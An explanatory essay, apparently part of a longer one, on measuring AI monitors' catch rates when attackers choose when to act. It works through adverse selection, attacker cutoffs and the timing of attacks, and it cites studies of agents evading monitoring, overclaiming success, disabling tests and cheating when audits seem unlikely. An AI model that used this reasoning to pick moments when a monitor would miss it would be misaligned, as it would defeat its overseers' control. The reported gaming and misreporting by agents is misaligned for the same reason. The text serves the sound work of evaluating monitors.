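# Measuring an AI monitor when attackers choose when to act

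## What a catch rate measures and why the attacker's choice changes it

An AI monitor is a system, usually an AI model, that reads what an AI agent or a user has done, scores how suspicious it is, and flags it when the score passes a threshold. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or editing files. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will do only what they intended, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so they want monitors.

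People usually summarize a monitor's quality by its catch rate, the share of attacks that it flags. A monitor that flags 86 attacks out of 100 has a catch rate of 86%. The catch rate depends as much on which attacks are in the test as on the monitor. Real attackers can choose when to act. If they act only when they expect the monitor to miss them, the attacks that happen are the ones it is worst at catching, and a catch rate measured on a different mix of attacks overstates how well the monitor protects against them.

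### Monitors and attackers

Some monitors work in real time and can block an action before it takes effect, while others work offline and review the record of what an agent has already done. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the offline routine at companies whose agents do internal work such as safety research and model training. A separate model reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags the suspicious ones. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged transcripts are worrying and decide what to do. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a routine with more stages at OpenAI, which uses probes on the model's internal activations, a model that reviews behavior, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and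 Hobbhahn of Apollo Research call AI monitors the main oversight that internally deployed agents now have.

The attacker may be the agent itself. GovAI worries that a misaligned model (roughly, one whose aims differ from its developer's) could use its access to sabotage research into the risks of AI. Agents have already misbehaved in much milder ways. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for the research organization Transluce, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of them and severe overselling of success in around 2%. Agents merged code into a project's main branch without permission and claimed approvals that review agents had never given. Some disabled a test after reasoning that they shouldn't.

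The attacker may also be a person who uses an obedient model for harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and commercial spyware vendors. Anthropic reports that the more sophisticated of them continuously test its safeguards.

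That last detail matters more for measurement than whether the attacker is a program or a person. Someone who keeps testing a safeguard can learn what gets past it. An agent might learn this from documents about the monitor, or infer it from a good sense of which actions look ordinary. An informed attacker is one that can tell, at least roughly, which attempts the monitor would miss. An uninformed attacker may be just as hostile, but it can't deliberately target the monitor's weak points.

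### The rates and their denominators

An opportunity is an occasion on which an attacker could act, whether or not it does, and an attempt is an opportunity on which it does act. Most of the confusion about monitoring figures comes from whether the denominator counts opportunities or attempts.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate | Attempts that the monitor flags | All attempts |
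| Miss rate | Attempts that the monitor lets through | All attempts |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless actions that the monitor flags | All harmless actions |
| Precision | Attempts that the monitor flags | All flagged actions |
| Base rate | Attempts | All actions |

The catch rate and the miss rate add up to one. Strictly, the catch rate is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, whether or not a person then reads the transcripts. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer.

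Lowering the threshold makes the monitor flag more attempts but also more harmless work. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate and is useless. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 language models 3,010 samples, half of them misbehavior and half harmless answers to the same tasks, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each. It found a similar tradeoff across most of the models, with lower miss rates accompanying higher false-alarm rates.

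Half of the samples in that benchmark are misbehavior. In deployment the share is presumably far smaller, and this changes what a flag is worth. Write *b* for the base rate, *C* for the catch rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = *bC* / (*bC* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

A monitor with a catch rate of 85.5% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 98.8% on a test set that is half attempts, so nearly every action it flags is a real attempt. If the same monitor checks a million actions, of which 100 are attempts, it flags about 86 of the attempts and 9,999 harmless actions. Its precision falls below 1%, and the reviewers would spend almost all of their time on false alarms.

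As with medical tests, a monitor's precision depends on the base rate, while its catch rate and false-alarm rate do not. But a catch rate measured in the laboratory carries over to deployment only if the attempts in deployment are about as easy to catch as those in the test.

Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on 153,581 samples to see whether practice on easily constructed misbehavior would help it catch subtler kinds. It improved mostly on misbehavior that resembled the training data. A monitor can be very good at catching one kind of attack and poor at catching another, so its average catch rate depends on how many of each the testers include. Before deployment there are usually no real attacks to measure, so testers stage their own, typically as transcripts in which an agent does something harmful. Their choices can greatly change the result. AISI's *Attack policy selection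 can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the testers generated the attacks.

### One monitor at 85.5% and at 30%

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 opportunities to take a harmful action. The monitor would catch an attempt with probability 0.95 on 700 of them, 0.80 on another 200, and 0.30 on the remaining 100. (The numbers are invented.) Perhaps the 700 involve commands that the monitor recognizes easily, and the 100 involve small changes scattered through long configuration files.

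If the attacker acts on every opportunity, the expected number of catches is

700 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.30 = 665 + 160 + 30 = 855

and the catch rate is 85.5%. This is the opportunity-weighted catch rate, the one that results when attackers act on every opportunity alike. A tester who staged attacks in the same proportions would get it too, give or take sampling error.

Now suppose the attacker knows where the monitor is weak and acts only on the 100 poorly covered opportunities. The same monitor, at the same threshold, catches 30 attempts and misses 70. The attempt-weighted catch rate, meaning the catch rate on the attempts that attackers choose to make, is 30%.

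| What the attacker does | Attempts | Expected catches | Expected misses | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on every opportunity | 1,000 | 855 | 145 | 85.5% |
| Acts on 100 opportunities at random | 100 | 85.5 | 14.5 | 85.5% |
| Acts where the catch probability is 0.80 or 0.30 | 300 | 190 | 110 | 63.3% |
| Acts only where it is 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The catch rate drops when an attacker tends to act on the opportunities where it is less likely to be caught. Acting less often does not lower the rate by itself. An attacker who acts on 100 opportunities at random faces the same 85.5% catch rate as one who acts on all 1,000.

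There is a short formula for this. Let *c* be the chance that the monitor would catch an attempt at a given opportunity, and *a* the chance that the attacker acts there. Averaging over all opportunities,

attempt-weighted rate − opportunity-weighted rate = covariance(*a*, *c*) / mean(*a*)

For the attacker who acts only on the 100 weak opportunities, the covariance is −0.0555 and the mean of *a* is 0.1. The gap is therefore −0.555, and the catch rate falls from 85.5% to 30%. An attacker who knows nothing about the monitor's weak points has a covariance of about zero, so its catch rate stays near 85.5%. A clumsy attacker who acts only on the 700 well-covered opportunities has a positive covariance, and the monitor catches it 95% of the time. Without some knowledge of the attacker, the example supports only a range from 30% to 95%. The catch rate gets closer to 30% as the attacker becomes better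 informed.

The opportunity-weighted rate also changes little when the monitor gets worse in its weak area, where performance matters most against an informed attacker. If the monitor missed every attempt there, the rate would fall only from 85.5% to 82.5%, a change that many readers of a safety report would overlook, while the informed attacker's chance of success would rise from 70% to 100%. The rate can also improve without reducing this attacker's chance of success. Raising the catch probability on the 700 well-covered opportunities from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase the rate from 85.5% to 88.3% but leave the attacker's chance of success at 70%.

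The selective attacker gets 70 attempts past the monitor, against 145 for the attacker who acts on everything, so if every success does the same harm, the selective attacker does less harm in total. The monitor has in effect deterred 900 attempts, which no catch rate includes. For small thefts, the total harm probably matters most. If one success is enough for a disaster, the relevant comparison is between a 14.5% chance that a randomly chosen attempt gets through and a 70% chance that a well-chosen one does.

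### Adverse selection

Economists have long studied the same problem in trade. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Siegelman, 2004) recounts that insurers coined the phrase "adverse selection" to describe customers using private knowledge of their own risk to decide whether to buy a policy. Life insurance priced for the average person is a bargain for someone who knows that death is near and a poor deal for someone who expects to live to a hundred, so the insurer ends up with customers who die sooner than average.

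*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) presents the best-known model of the problem, a market for used cars. Owners learn over time whether their car is good or bad (a "lemon"). Buyers cannot tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is less than a good car is worth and more than a lemon is worth, so owners keep the good cars and sell the lemons.

Akerlof gives a numerical example. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. A buyer who knows only that the average quality is 1 would expect a car to be worth 1.5, and might offer 1.2, expecting to gain 0.3. But only owners whose cars have a quality below 1.2 accept. Those cars have an average quality of 0.6 and are worth 0.9 to the buyer, who loses 0.3 on average. Offering less does not help, because at any price *p*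 up to 2, the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2 and are worth only three quarters of *p* to the buyer. In this version of the model nobody trades, even though every sale at the right price would have benefited both sides.

A tester who reports 85.5% as a forecast for the monitor above makes the same mistake as the buyer. The tester averages over all the attacks that could occur, when the forecast should average over the attacks the attacker chooses to make.

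*Toward a Broader Conception of Adverse Selection* (Heicklen, 2024) applies the idea far outside markets. Heicklen argues that when someone else's choice helped make a deal available, we should judge what the deal is worth given that choice. A parking space on a crowded street may be empty because locals know about a rule that a visitor doesn't. A buyer is most likely to accept an offer of shares at a fixed price when the buyer has reason to think they are worth more. The deal may still be good, but it is worse than it looked before the other side agreed to it, and dealers in financial markets account for this in the prices they quote.

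Critics of the essay object that economists use "adverse selection" to mean something else, a game in which one side cannot tell good types from bad, offers terms suited to the average, and so drives the good types out of the market. The harm, on their account, is that worthwhile trades never happen. When a diner sees an empty restaurant at seven in the evening and goes elsewhere, no market has broken down. These critics accept that what Heicklen describes is real, but they consider it ordinary conditional reasoning rather than adverse selection.

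The critics have a point about several of the examples, some of which involve no obvious difference in information. The evidence on how the term "adverse selection" has been used is more mixed. An insurance textbook that Akerlof quotes comes close to the wider use, tying adverse selection to the customer's freedom to buy or not, to choose the amount of cover and to keep or drop the policy. Akerlof (2003), in *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, traced the problem back to horse traders, who had always wondered about a man eager to sell his horse, and thought their question "at least minimally present in every market transaction".

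The wider sense is more useful for monitors, as long as it keeps the economists' difference in information. In that sense, the better-informed party takes part only when it expects to gain at the other's expense. Attackers stop trying opportunities that the monitor covers well, much as sellers keep good used cars off the market. The parallel is incomplete, because buyer and seller both lose when a good car goes unsold, but only the attacker loses when an attack isn't attempted. A car buyer can also refuse to buy, whereas a company that runs AI agents cannot decline an attack. It can only change the monitor, check more of the work by hand, or give the agents less to do.

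Private knowledge does damage only if someone acts on it. Siegelman considers adverse selection an exaggerated threat in insurance, and a similar doubt is reasonable about AI agents, which might not know where a monitor is weak or might fail to use what they know. However, *Attack Selection in Agentic AI Control Evaluations Meaningfully Decreases Safety* (2026) found that, in simulations, AI attackers are much harder to catch when they choose when to act than when they attack indiscriminately. How far the catch rate falls depends on what the attacker knows and on its cutoff, the highest chance of detection at which it still acts.

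## Work out when an attacker would act

The fall from 85.5% to 30% in the three-group example rested on an assumption, that the attacker acts only on the 100 weakly covered opportunities. Whether it would do so depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose the attacker gains *G* if it acts and the monitor misses it, loses *L* if the monitor catches it, and gets nothing if it does not act. For an agent the loss might be a shutdown or retraining, and for a person a closed account or a prosecution. If the monitor catches the attempt with probability *c*, acting is worth on average

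(1 − *c*)*G* − *cL*

which is positive when

*c* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the attacker's cutoff. It depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*, so the evaluator can set *G* to 1 and ask how bad detection would be by comparison.

### The cutoff in the three-group example

The monitor catches 95% of attempts on 700 opportunities, 80% on 200 and 30% on 100. Using three different losses gives quite different results.

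| Gain | Loss | Cutoff | Attempts | Expected misses | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 300 | 110 | 63.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Harsher consequences make the monitor look worse here. When the loss rises from 0.1 to 1, the attacker passes up the 200 opportunities with middling coverage, so fewer attacks succeed, but the catch rate halves. When the loss reaches 4, the monitor deters every attack, which leaves no catch rate to compute.

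The evaluator only needs to know which side of a few breakpoints the ratio of loss to gain falls on, not the exact loss. For example, any loss between 0.25 and about 2.3 times the gain puts the cutoff between 0.80 and 0.30, and the attacker then acts only on the weakest group.

The formula assumes that catching an attempt stops it. But an offline monitor may flag the transcript only after the harm is done, in which case the attacker keeps its gain and also suffers the loss. The attacker then acts whenever *G* > *cL*, so the cutoff is *G*/*L*. With a gain and a loss of 1, it acts on all 1,000 opportunities, since even certain detection would only cancel the gain. The catch rate is back at 85.5%, but all 1,000 attempts now do harm.

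### Evidence that people and agents weigh the odds

US taxpayers cheat most where detection is weak. They report wages, which employers also report to the government, with 99% accuracy, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The net misreporting rate is about 55% for income that others report rarely or not at all. Not all of this difference comes from taxpayers considering the risk of getting caught. The IRS, the US tax agency, finds that compliance is higher still where employers also withhold the tax, which removes much of the opportunity to cheat as well as raising the risk.

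The evidence for AI agents is newer and more mixed. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a purchasing assistant. The models' instructions included a regulation requiring certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400, which the company would keep even if an auditor noticed. One version of the instructions described an audit as unlikely and the fine as $2,400, while another described an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200. An agent that cared only about money would break the rule in the first version, because the fine equals the saving and the company is unlikely to be audited. It would comply in the second if "likely" means more than one chance in three.

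Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like that. It complied in 34% of trials with the unlikely audit and in 100% with the likely one. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time even with the unlikely audit, as though no saving would justify a violation. (With 25 trials per condition, the individual percentages are rough.)

Gemini also complied in 100% of trials when the instructions mentioned no penalty, which the cutoff rule cannot explain if the fine is the only loss. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centers, where fining parents for late pickups led to more late pickups, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price. In the formula, *L* can include a reluctance to break rules, and a small explicit penalty may replace that reluctance instead of adding to it. An evaluator who sets *L* equal to the official punishment could therefore set it too high or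 too low.

A warning about oversight also affects some agents much more than others. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. Half the runs included a note that a human auditor would review every file change. The note cut cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% of runs to 75%, and by Kimi K3 from 57 of 60 runs to 26. It made little difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run with or without the note, and two Claude models never cheated. The preregistered test, which pooled five of the models, found no significant effect after correction for multiple tests, so the differences between models are only suggestive. But in 35% of the runs with cheating, the agent considered in its reasoning whether a grader,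 reviewer or auditor would notice.

These agents took shortcuts toward goals they had been given, and they learned about the oversight from a sentence in their instructions, so they were not attackers in the full sense. Still, the results are a reason to estimate the cutoff separately for each model and to include one profile for an agent that ignores the odds.

### Attackers who misjudge the monitor

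So far the attacker has known exactly which opportunities are weak. Suppose instead that it recognizes 80% of the weak group and mistakes 10% of the other opportunities for weak ones. It acts on 80 weak opportunities, 20 from the middle group and 70 from the best-covered group, 170 in all. The monitor is expected to catch

80 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.80 + 70 × 0.95 = 24 + 16 + 66.5 = 106.5

of them, a catch rate of 62.6%. That is less than half of the fall that a perfectly informed attacker would cause.

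The attacker also has a base-rate problem. Only a tenth of the opportunities are weak, so if it mistakes 10% of the others for weak ones, it gets more false finds (90) than true ones (80). These mistakes therefore matter far more than the weak opportunities it overlooks.

| Weak opportunities recognized | Others mistaken for weak | Attempts | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 30% |
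| 80% | 0% | 80 | 30% |
| 80% | 1% | 89 | 36.2% |
| 80% | 5% | 125 | 52.2% |
| 80% | 10% | 170 | 62.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 800 | 85.5% |

The last row describes an attacker that is guessing. Reducing an attacker's prediction mistakes from 10% to 1% lowers the catch rate by 26 percentage points.

An attacker that knows how unreliable its judgment is should also compare the 62.6% with its cutoff. If the gain and the loss are equal, the cutoff is 50%, so this attacker should not act at all, even on opportunities that look weak. Attacking would become worthwhile only if it cut its mistakes to about 4%. An overconfident attacker would act anyway, and the monitor would catch most of its attempts. The cutoff rule therefore uses the attacker's estimate of *c*, while the catch rate depends on the true value.

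Beliefs about detection change with experience. Lochner's *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System* found that young men who commit crimes and avoid arrest lower their estimate of the chance of arrest, while those who are arrested raise it. Youths with lower estimates are also more likely to commit crimes later. Okamoto and colleagues saw large shifts from a single sentence. Under weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the instructions said that a peer company had been fined. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 28 points. An attacker can therefore come to consider more or fewer opportunities safe enough, even if its cutoff stays fixed.

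### Waiting for a better chance

The one-shot rule leaves out the future. An attacker usually expects further opportunities, and detection may cost it all of them. Let *V* be what those future chances are worth and *d* a discount between 0 and 1, which is lower when the attacker is impatient or doubts that it will still be around. If the attacker does nothing now, it keeps *dV*. If it acts and the monitor misses it, it gets *G* and still has *dV*. If the monitor catches it, it loses *L* and has no future chances. It should act when

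(1 − *c*)(*G* + *dV*) − *cL* > *dV*

which rearranges to

*c* < *G* / (*G* + *L* + *dV*).

Forfeiting future opportunities works like an extra penalty, and it can matter even when the official penalty is trivial. The attacker with a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.1 acted on both the weak and the middle group. Suppose opportunities instead arrive one at a time, in the same proportions, with *d* at 0.9. If the attacker acts only on weak opportunities, its future chances are worth about 0.53. This lowers its cutoff from 0.91 to 0.635, so it no longer acts on the middle group, where the monitor catches 80%. The attacker's patience alone reduces the catch rate from 63.3% to 30%.

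This reverses once *d* drops below about 0.71. An agent that sees at least a 30% chance that its developer will replace it before the next opportunity would go back to attacking the middle group, even if it had no other reason to discount the future. Attempts should therefore become more frequent and less carefully chosen as a replacement date approaches.

A method of attack can also stop working while the attacker is still able to act. If the developer is about to fix the monitor's blind spot, waiting does not preserve the method for later, so *dV* shrinks toward zero and the cutoff returns to *G*/(*G* + *L*). The nearest thing to hard data comes from zero-days, software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) puts their average life expectancy at 6.9 years and the chance that someone else finds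 a given one at 5.7% a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, about a quarter of exploits last no more than 1.5 years and another quarter last more than 9.5 years.

With lifetimes like those, holding a flaw in reserve carries little risk. But those figures predate AI systems finding flaws in bulk. Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 high-severity vulnerabilities through the company's Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones China is trying to copy*. A 2026 forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, suggests that holders of secret flaws may now rush to use them before someone patches them. The post also says they may not rush, because AI may not find the flaws that humans value most, an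 important target may still be worth the wait, and holders who expect AI to supply new flaws may feel less urgency about the old ones. But expecting replacements could just as well encourage use, since a flaw that is easy to replace has a low *V*, which gives its holder less reason to wait.

We mostly have to guess how patient AI agents are in this sense. Ozer and Nti gave seven models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. All seven were patient at first. Adding a sentence that told them they were under pressure raised their discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation, and 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier round of answers in the same conversation. The models seem to have been responding to conversational cues more than showing a stable trait, and choosing between hypothetical sums of money is very different from deciding when to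 sabotage something. An evaluator would do better to base *d* on the deployment, such as how often the company replaces its agents and updates its monitors.

### Saving a method for high stakes

If every opportunity offers the same gain, the attacker above will never turn down the weak group, however patient it is, because no better opportunity will come. Real opportunities offer different gains, which gives an attacker two reasons to behave well when the gain is small.

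With a loss of 4 and a gain of 1, the attacker in the example never acted. If the loss stays at 4 but the gain rises, it starts to attack the weak group at gains above 1.7, the middle group above 16, and the best-covered group above 76. An agent that made no attempts on a thousand routine tasks could therefore attack the first important one, even if its aims and the monitor stayed the same.

The other reason is that acting on a small occasion may spoil a method that would be more useful later. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studies this problem for governments that hold a means of surprise, such as a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon. Using it risks revealing it, so the government has to decide which events are important enough to justify the risk.

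Axelrod illustrates the decision with a dice game. The figures fit a game in which a player pays $3.50 for each roll and, on stopping, collects $3 for every point showing. A player who always stops at the first roll makes $7 on average. One who waits for a three or better makes $8.25, the best result. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls cost too much. The best policy is thus to set a threshold and stop at the first roll that meets it. Axelrod proved that a threshold is optimal for this type of model, though not for a broader class. The game ignores risk aversion and the possibility that the player runs out of money while waiting.

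A good record in small matters is therefore weak evidence of how someone will act in large ones. A source who always reports accurately on minor events may be honest, or may be a double agent building trust in order to deceive about a major one. Axelrod suggests that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting an opponent when the stakes become large.

Two of Axelrod's side remarks are useful for AI deployments. First, if the risk of losing a method grows with time rather than with each event, long gaps between events make waiting riskier, so an agent that rarely gets an opportunity has more reason to use the one it has. Second, negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that no single stage is worth a betrayal. A company could similarly split up permissions so that no one action is much more valuable to an attacker than the rest.

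### The Axelrod and Iliev model

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applies the argument to computer attacks. In its model, the attacker knows the current stakes *s* and the distribution of future stakes, but not when high stakes will come. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that a method will still work next period if the attacker does not use it now. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next period if the attacker does use it now. The attacker uses the method whenever the stakes reach a chosen threshold *T*.

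Write *q* for the chance that the stakes reach *T*, *m* for the average stakes when they do, and *d* for the discount as before. The value of holding the method is

*V* = *q*(*m* + *dSV*) + (1 − *q*)*dPV*

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *qm* / (1 − *dP* + *qd*(*P* − *S*)).

The best *T* is the one that makes *V* largest. It also follows from what the attacker loses by acting. Using the method reduces the method's chance of survival from *P* to *S*, so the attacker loses *d*(*P* − *S*)*V* in future value and should act when the current stakes exceed that amount.

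In the main example, the stakes each year are the roll of a die, *d* is 0.9, and using the attack halves its chance of survival. If persistence is 0.1, the attacker should act on any roll. At 0.8 it should wait for a three or higher, and at 1.0 for a four or higher. Greater stealth lowers the threshold. With persistence at 0.8, the best threshold is three when stealth is 0.1, but when stealth is also 0.8, the attacker risks nothing by acting and should always act.

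Rare events with very large stakes make waiting more attractive. If the six faces are changed to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with persistence still at 1.0 and stealth at 0.5, the formula gives a threshold of 16. A defender who watched this attacker only on occasions worth 8 or less would see no attempts, however many occasions there were. By contrast, criminals who sell stolen card numbers face stakes that hardly vary from day to day, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that they should use a method as soon as they can and for as long as they can.

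The paper compares the model with four cases, and finds that three fit:

- Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four zero-days, any of which someone might have patched, so its persistence was probably low. It stayed hidden for 17 months, and the stakes were high. The model favors immediate use.
- An attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, reached 30,000 workstations. The company noticed and stopped it promptly, and finished cleaning up within four days. Stealth was poor, but Iran presumably thought the moment important enough for a hasty response.
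- Everyday espionage attributed to the Chinese army, which China denies, goes on when the stakes are only moderate. Low persistence could explain this, as could high stealth against careless targets.
- China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 does not fit. China controlled 97% of world exports and could have kept that leverage for years, but using it prompted other countries to develop their own supply. The model favors waiting for a more important dispute.

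These cases give the model only weak support. Axelrod and Iliev infer some of the stakes and expectations from the timing of the attack itself, so they could make the model fit most timings. The rare-earth case at least shows that an attacker's choice can contradict the model. It also shows that real attackers don't always wait when they should, so an evaluator should not assume perfect patience.

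### Can anyone measure the quantities?

Soon after the paper appeared, Eerke Boiten objected on a University of Kent blog that using the model requires guessing some probabilities and then trying to "measure some unmeasurables", including the size of the attack's effect. The case studies never assign values to the variables, so the formula produces no results in them. Boiten still found the concepts very useful for discussing what would make an attacker act earlier or later.

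In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin accept that historical data could yield estimates of stealth and persistence. Their main objection is that the stakes are too poorly defined to use. They point out that people in a polarized political setting treat every situation as high-stakes. They also object that the model draws each period's stakes independently of the last, and that it omits losses that come long after the attack, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany learned that its chancellor's phone had been tapped.

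The alternative model leaves out the stakes and solves for the best time to deploy. An attack brings gains while it stays hidden and losses after discovery. If gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should deploy at once when the total value of doing so is positive, and otherwise never. The formula mistakenly reduces only the first period's gain for the chance that the method has already expired. It should reduce later gains and losses too, because an expired method would bring none. The rule still holds after this correction, because waiting then multiplies the whole value by a number below one, which can make a good attack less valuable but can't make a bad one good.

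Paulson and Griffin also let the gain drift up and down at random, and simulated 10,000 paths of ten steps each. Large swings favored early deployment, and small swings favored late deployment. But they picked the best moment on each path after seeing the whole path, which a real attacker cannot do, so this result is a poor guide to behavior. They also chose the numbers for the four historical cases themselves, such as 0.2 for Stuxnet's persistence and 0.8 for its stealth. Their verdicts mostly agree with Axelrod and Iliev's, including on rare earths.

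The alternative is an improvement because it makes losses explicit, but it does not solve the measurement problem. The now-or-never rule also assumes that gains never rise, yet rising gains are the only reason for an attacker to save a method. The measurement problem is somewhat smaller for AI monitors than for states, because testers can estimate the chance of detection with staged attacks and a company knows how often it updates its monitor. The attacker's gains and losses are still matters of judgment, so these models are best used to learn whether a change favors acting now or waiting, and at what values the attacker's choice would switch.

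### What the evaluator must write down

An attempt-weighted catch rate depends on four judgments, and the evaluator should record each of them before calculating it.

Evaluators should state what the attacker wants to gain, how much the gain varies between opportunities, and whether the attacker keeps it if the monitor flags the action afterwards. If a few opportunities are worth far more than the rest, they need their own cutoff, because the attacker accepts worse odds on them and an average gain would hide this.

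An attacker's expected loss depends on what happens after a flag. A flag that no reviewer reads does the attacker no harm, so if people follow up only half of the flags, the expected loss is half what it would be if they followed up all of them. For an AI agent, the estimate should include reluctance to break rules only if tests of that particular model support it, both under pressure and in calm conditions. In Okamoto and colleagues' tests, a deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models when the rule was neutrally worded, enforcement was weak and the instructions didn't separately order the model to obey the law.

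Two numbers can describe the attacker's knowledge, the share of weak opportunities it recognizes and the share of other opportunities it mistakes for weak. One way to estimate them is to give the agent's own model the documents and feedback the deployed agent would have, then ask it to predict the monitor's verdicts on staged attacks. The model might hide its ability, so the result is better treated as a lower bound on its knowledge.

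An evaluation should specify how patient the attacker is assumed to be, based on how many more opportunities it can expect, the chance that it and its method survive until the next one, and whether a single detection would end all future opportunities. A person who can open a new account after each ban loses little by being caught, while an agent whose developer would retrain it after a single incident may lose a lot.

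Ranges reflect the uncertainty here better than single values, and they are often manageable. Suppose the evaluator judges that the attacker's loss is half its gain, that it has no reason to wait, and that it recognizes 80% of the weak group. The cutoff is then 67%. If the attacker mistakes 1% of the other opportunities for weak ones, the catch rate is 36%, and at 10% it is 63%. Above about 13%, so many of the opportunities it picks are not weak that it would do better not to act, provided it knows how unreliable its picks are.

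## Compute the risk of an action given that someone chose to take it

A monitor's catch rate is the probability that it flags an action, given that the action is an attack. The people who run a monitor usually need the reverse, the probability that an agent's action was an attack given that the monitor let it pass. Securities dealers face a similar question whenever they quote a price, and economists in the 1980s worked out how they should answer it.

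### Why a dealer quotes two prices

A share dealer quotes an ask, at which it will sell, and a lower bid, at which it will buy. Anyone can trade at either price. Some customers trade because they need cash or have savings to invest. Others know something about the company that the dealer does not. They buy only when the ask is too low and sell only when the bid is too high, so the dealer loses money to them. This is adverse selection, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

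The person on the other side of a trade comes from the group of investors who have a reason to trade, which is much smaller than the investing public. Treynor (1981), in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?*, observed that a trader naturally imagines a random member of the public instead. Treynor thought that this costs a trader far more than commissions and taxes do.

Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread*, treated a dealer's quote as a pair of options given to informed traders. An option is a right to buy or sell at a fixed price. Informed traders use theirs only when it is profitable, and the dealer recovers the losses from everyone else through the spread, the gap between the ask and the bid. An option is worth more when the share price varies more, so in their model the spread is wider for shares with more variable returns.

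In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) worked out which quotes let a dealer break even. They assumed that the dealer has no costs and that competition drives its profit to zero, so any spread is due to informed traders alone.

A simple version of their model has an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 1, with even odds. A share *m* of the customers know which. They buy if the asset is worth 1 and sell if it is worth 0. The other customers buy or sell with equal probability, whatever the asset is worth. The chance that the next customer buys is therefore

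*m* + (1 − *m*)/2 = (1 + *m*)/2 if the asset is worth 1, and

(1 − *m*)/2 if it is worth 0.

The two values are equally likely, so half of all customers buy. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the asset is worth 1 if the next customer buys it:

0.5 × (1 + *m*)/2 ÷ 0.5 = (1 + *m*)/2

Because the asset pays either 1 or 0, its average value when someone buys it equals the probability that it pays 1 given the purchase, so the dealer breaks even by asking (1 + *m*)/2. The same reasoning for a sale gives a bid of (1 − *m*)/2. The spread equals *m*, the share of informed customers.

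If a fifth of customers are informed, the ask is 0.6 and the bid is 0.4. Out of 1,000 customers, the 200 informed ones gain 0.4 each, or 80 in total. The other 800 lose 0.1 each on average, also 80 in total. A dealer who quoted 0.5 to everyone would lose 100 to the informed customers and earn nothing from the rest.

The dealer does this calculation before anyone trades. At that point the asset is worth 0.5 on average, but the dealer would value it at 0.6 after seeing the next customer buy. A dealer who waited for the purchase before updating its estimate would have sold for 0.5 something it now values at 0.6. Glosten and Milgrom therefore require that the dealer never regret a trade it has to make, so the quote must account in advance for what the customer's decision implies about the asset.

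### The risk of a passed action

An operator, meaning the company or team that runs a monitor, can reason in the same way. It should ask what it would believe about an action if an agent took it and the monitor passed it. With *b*, *C* and *F* again standing for the base rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(attack, given a pass) = *b*(1 − *C*) / (*b*(1 − *C*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*))

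Suppose that one action in a thousand is an attack and that the monitor flags 1% of harmless actions. With the 85.5% catch rate from the three-group example, the risk is

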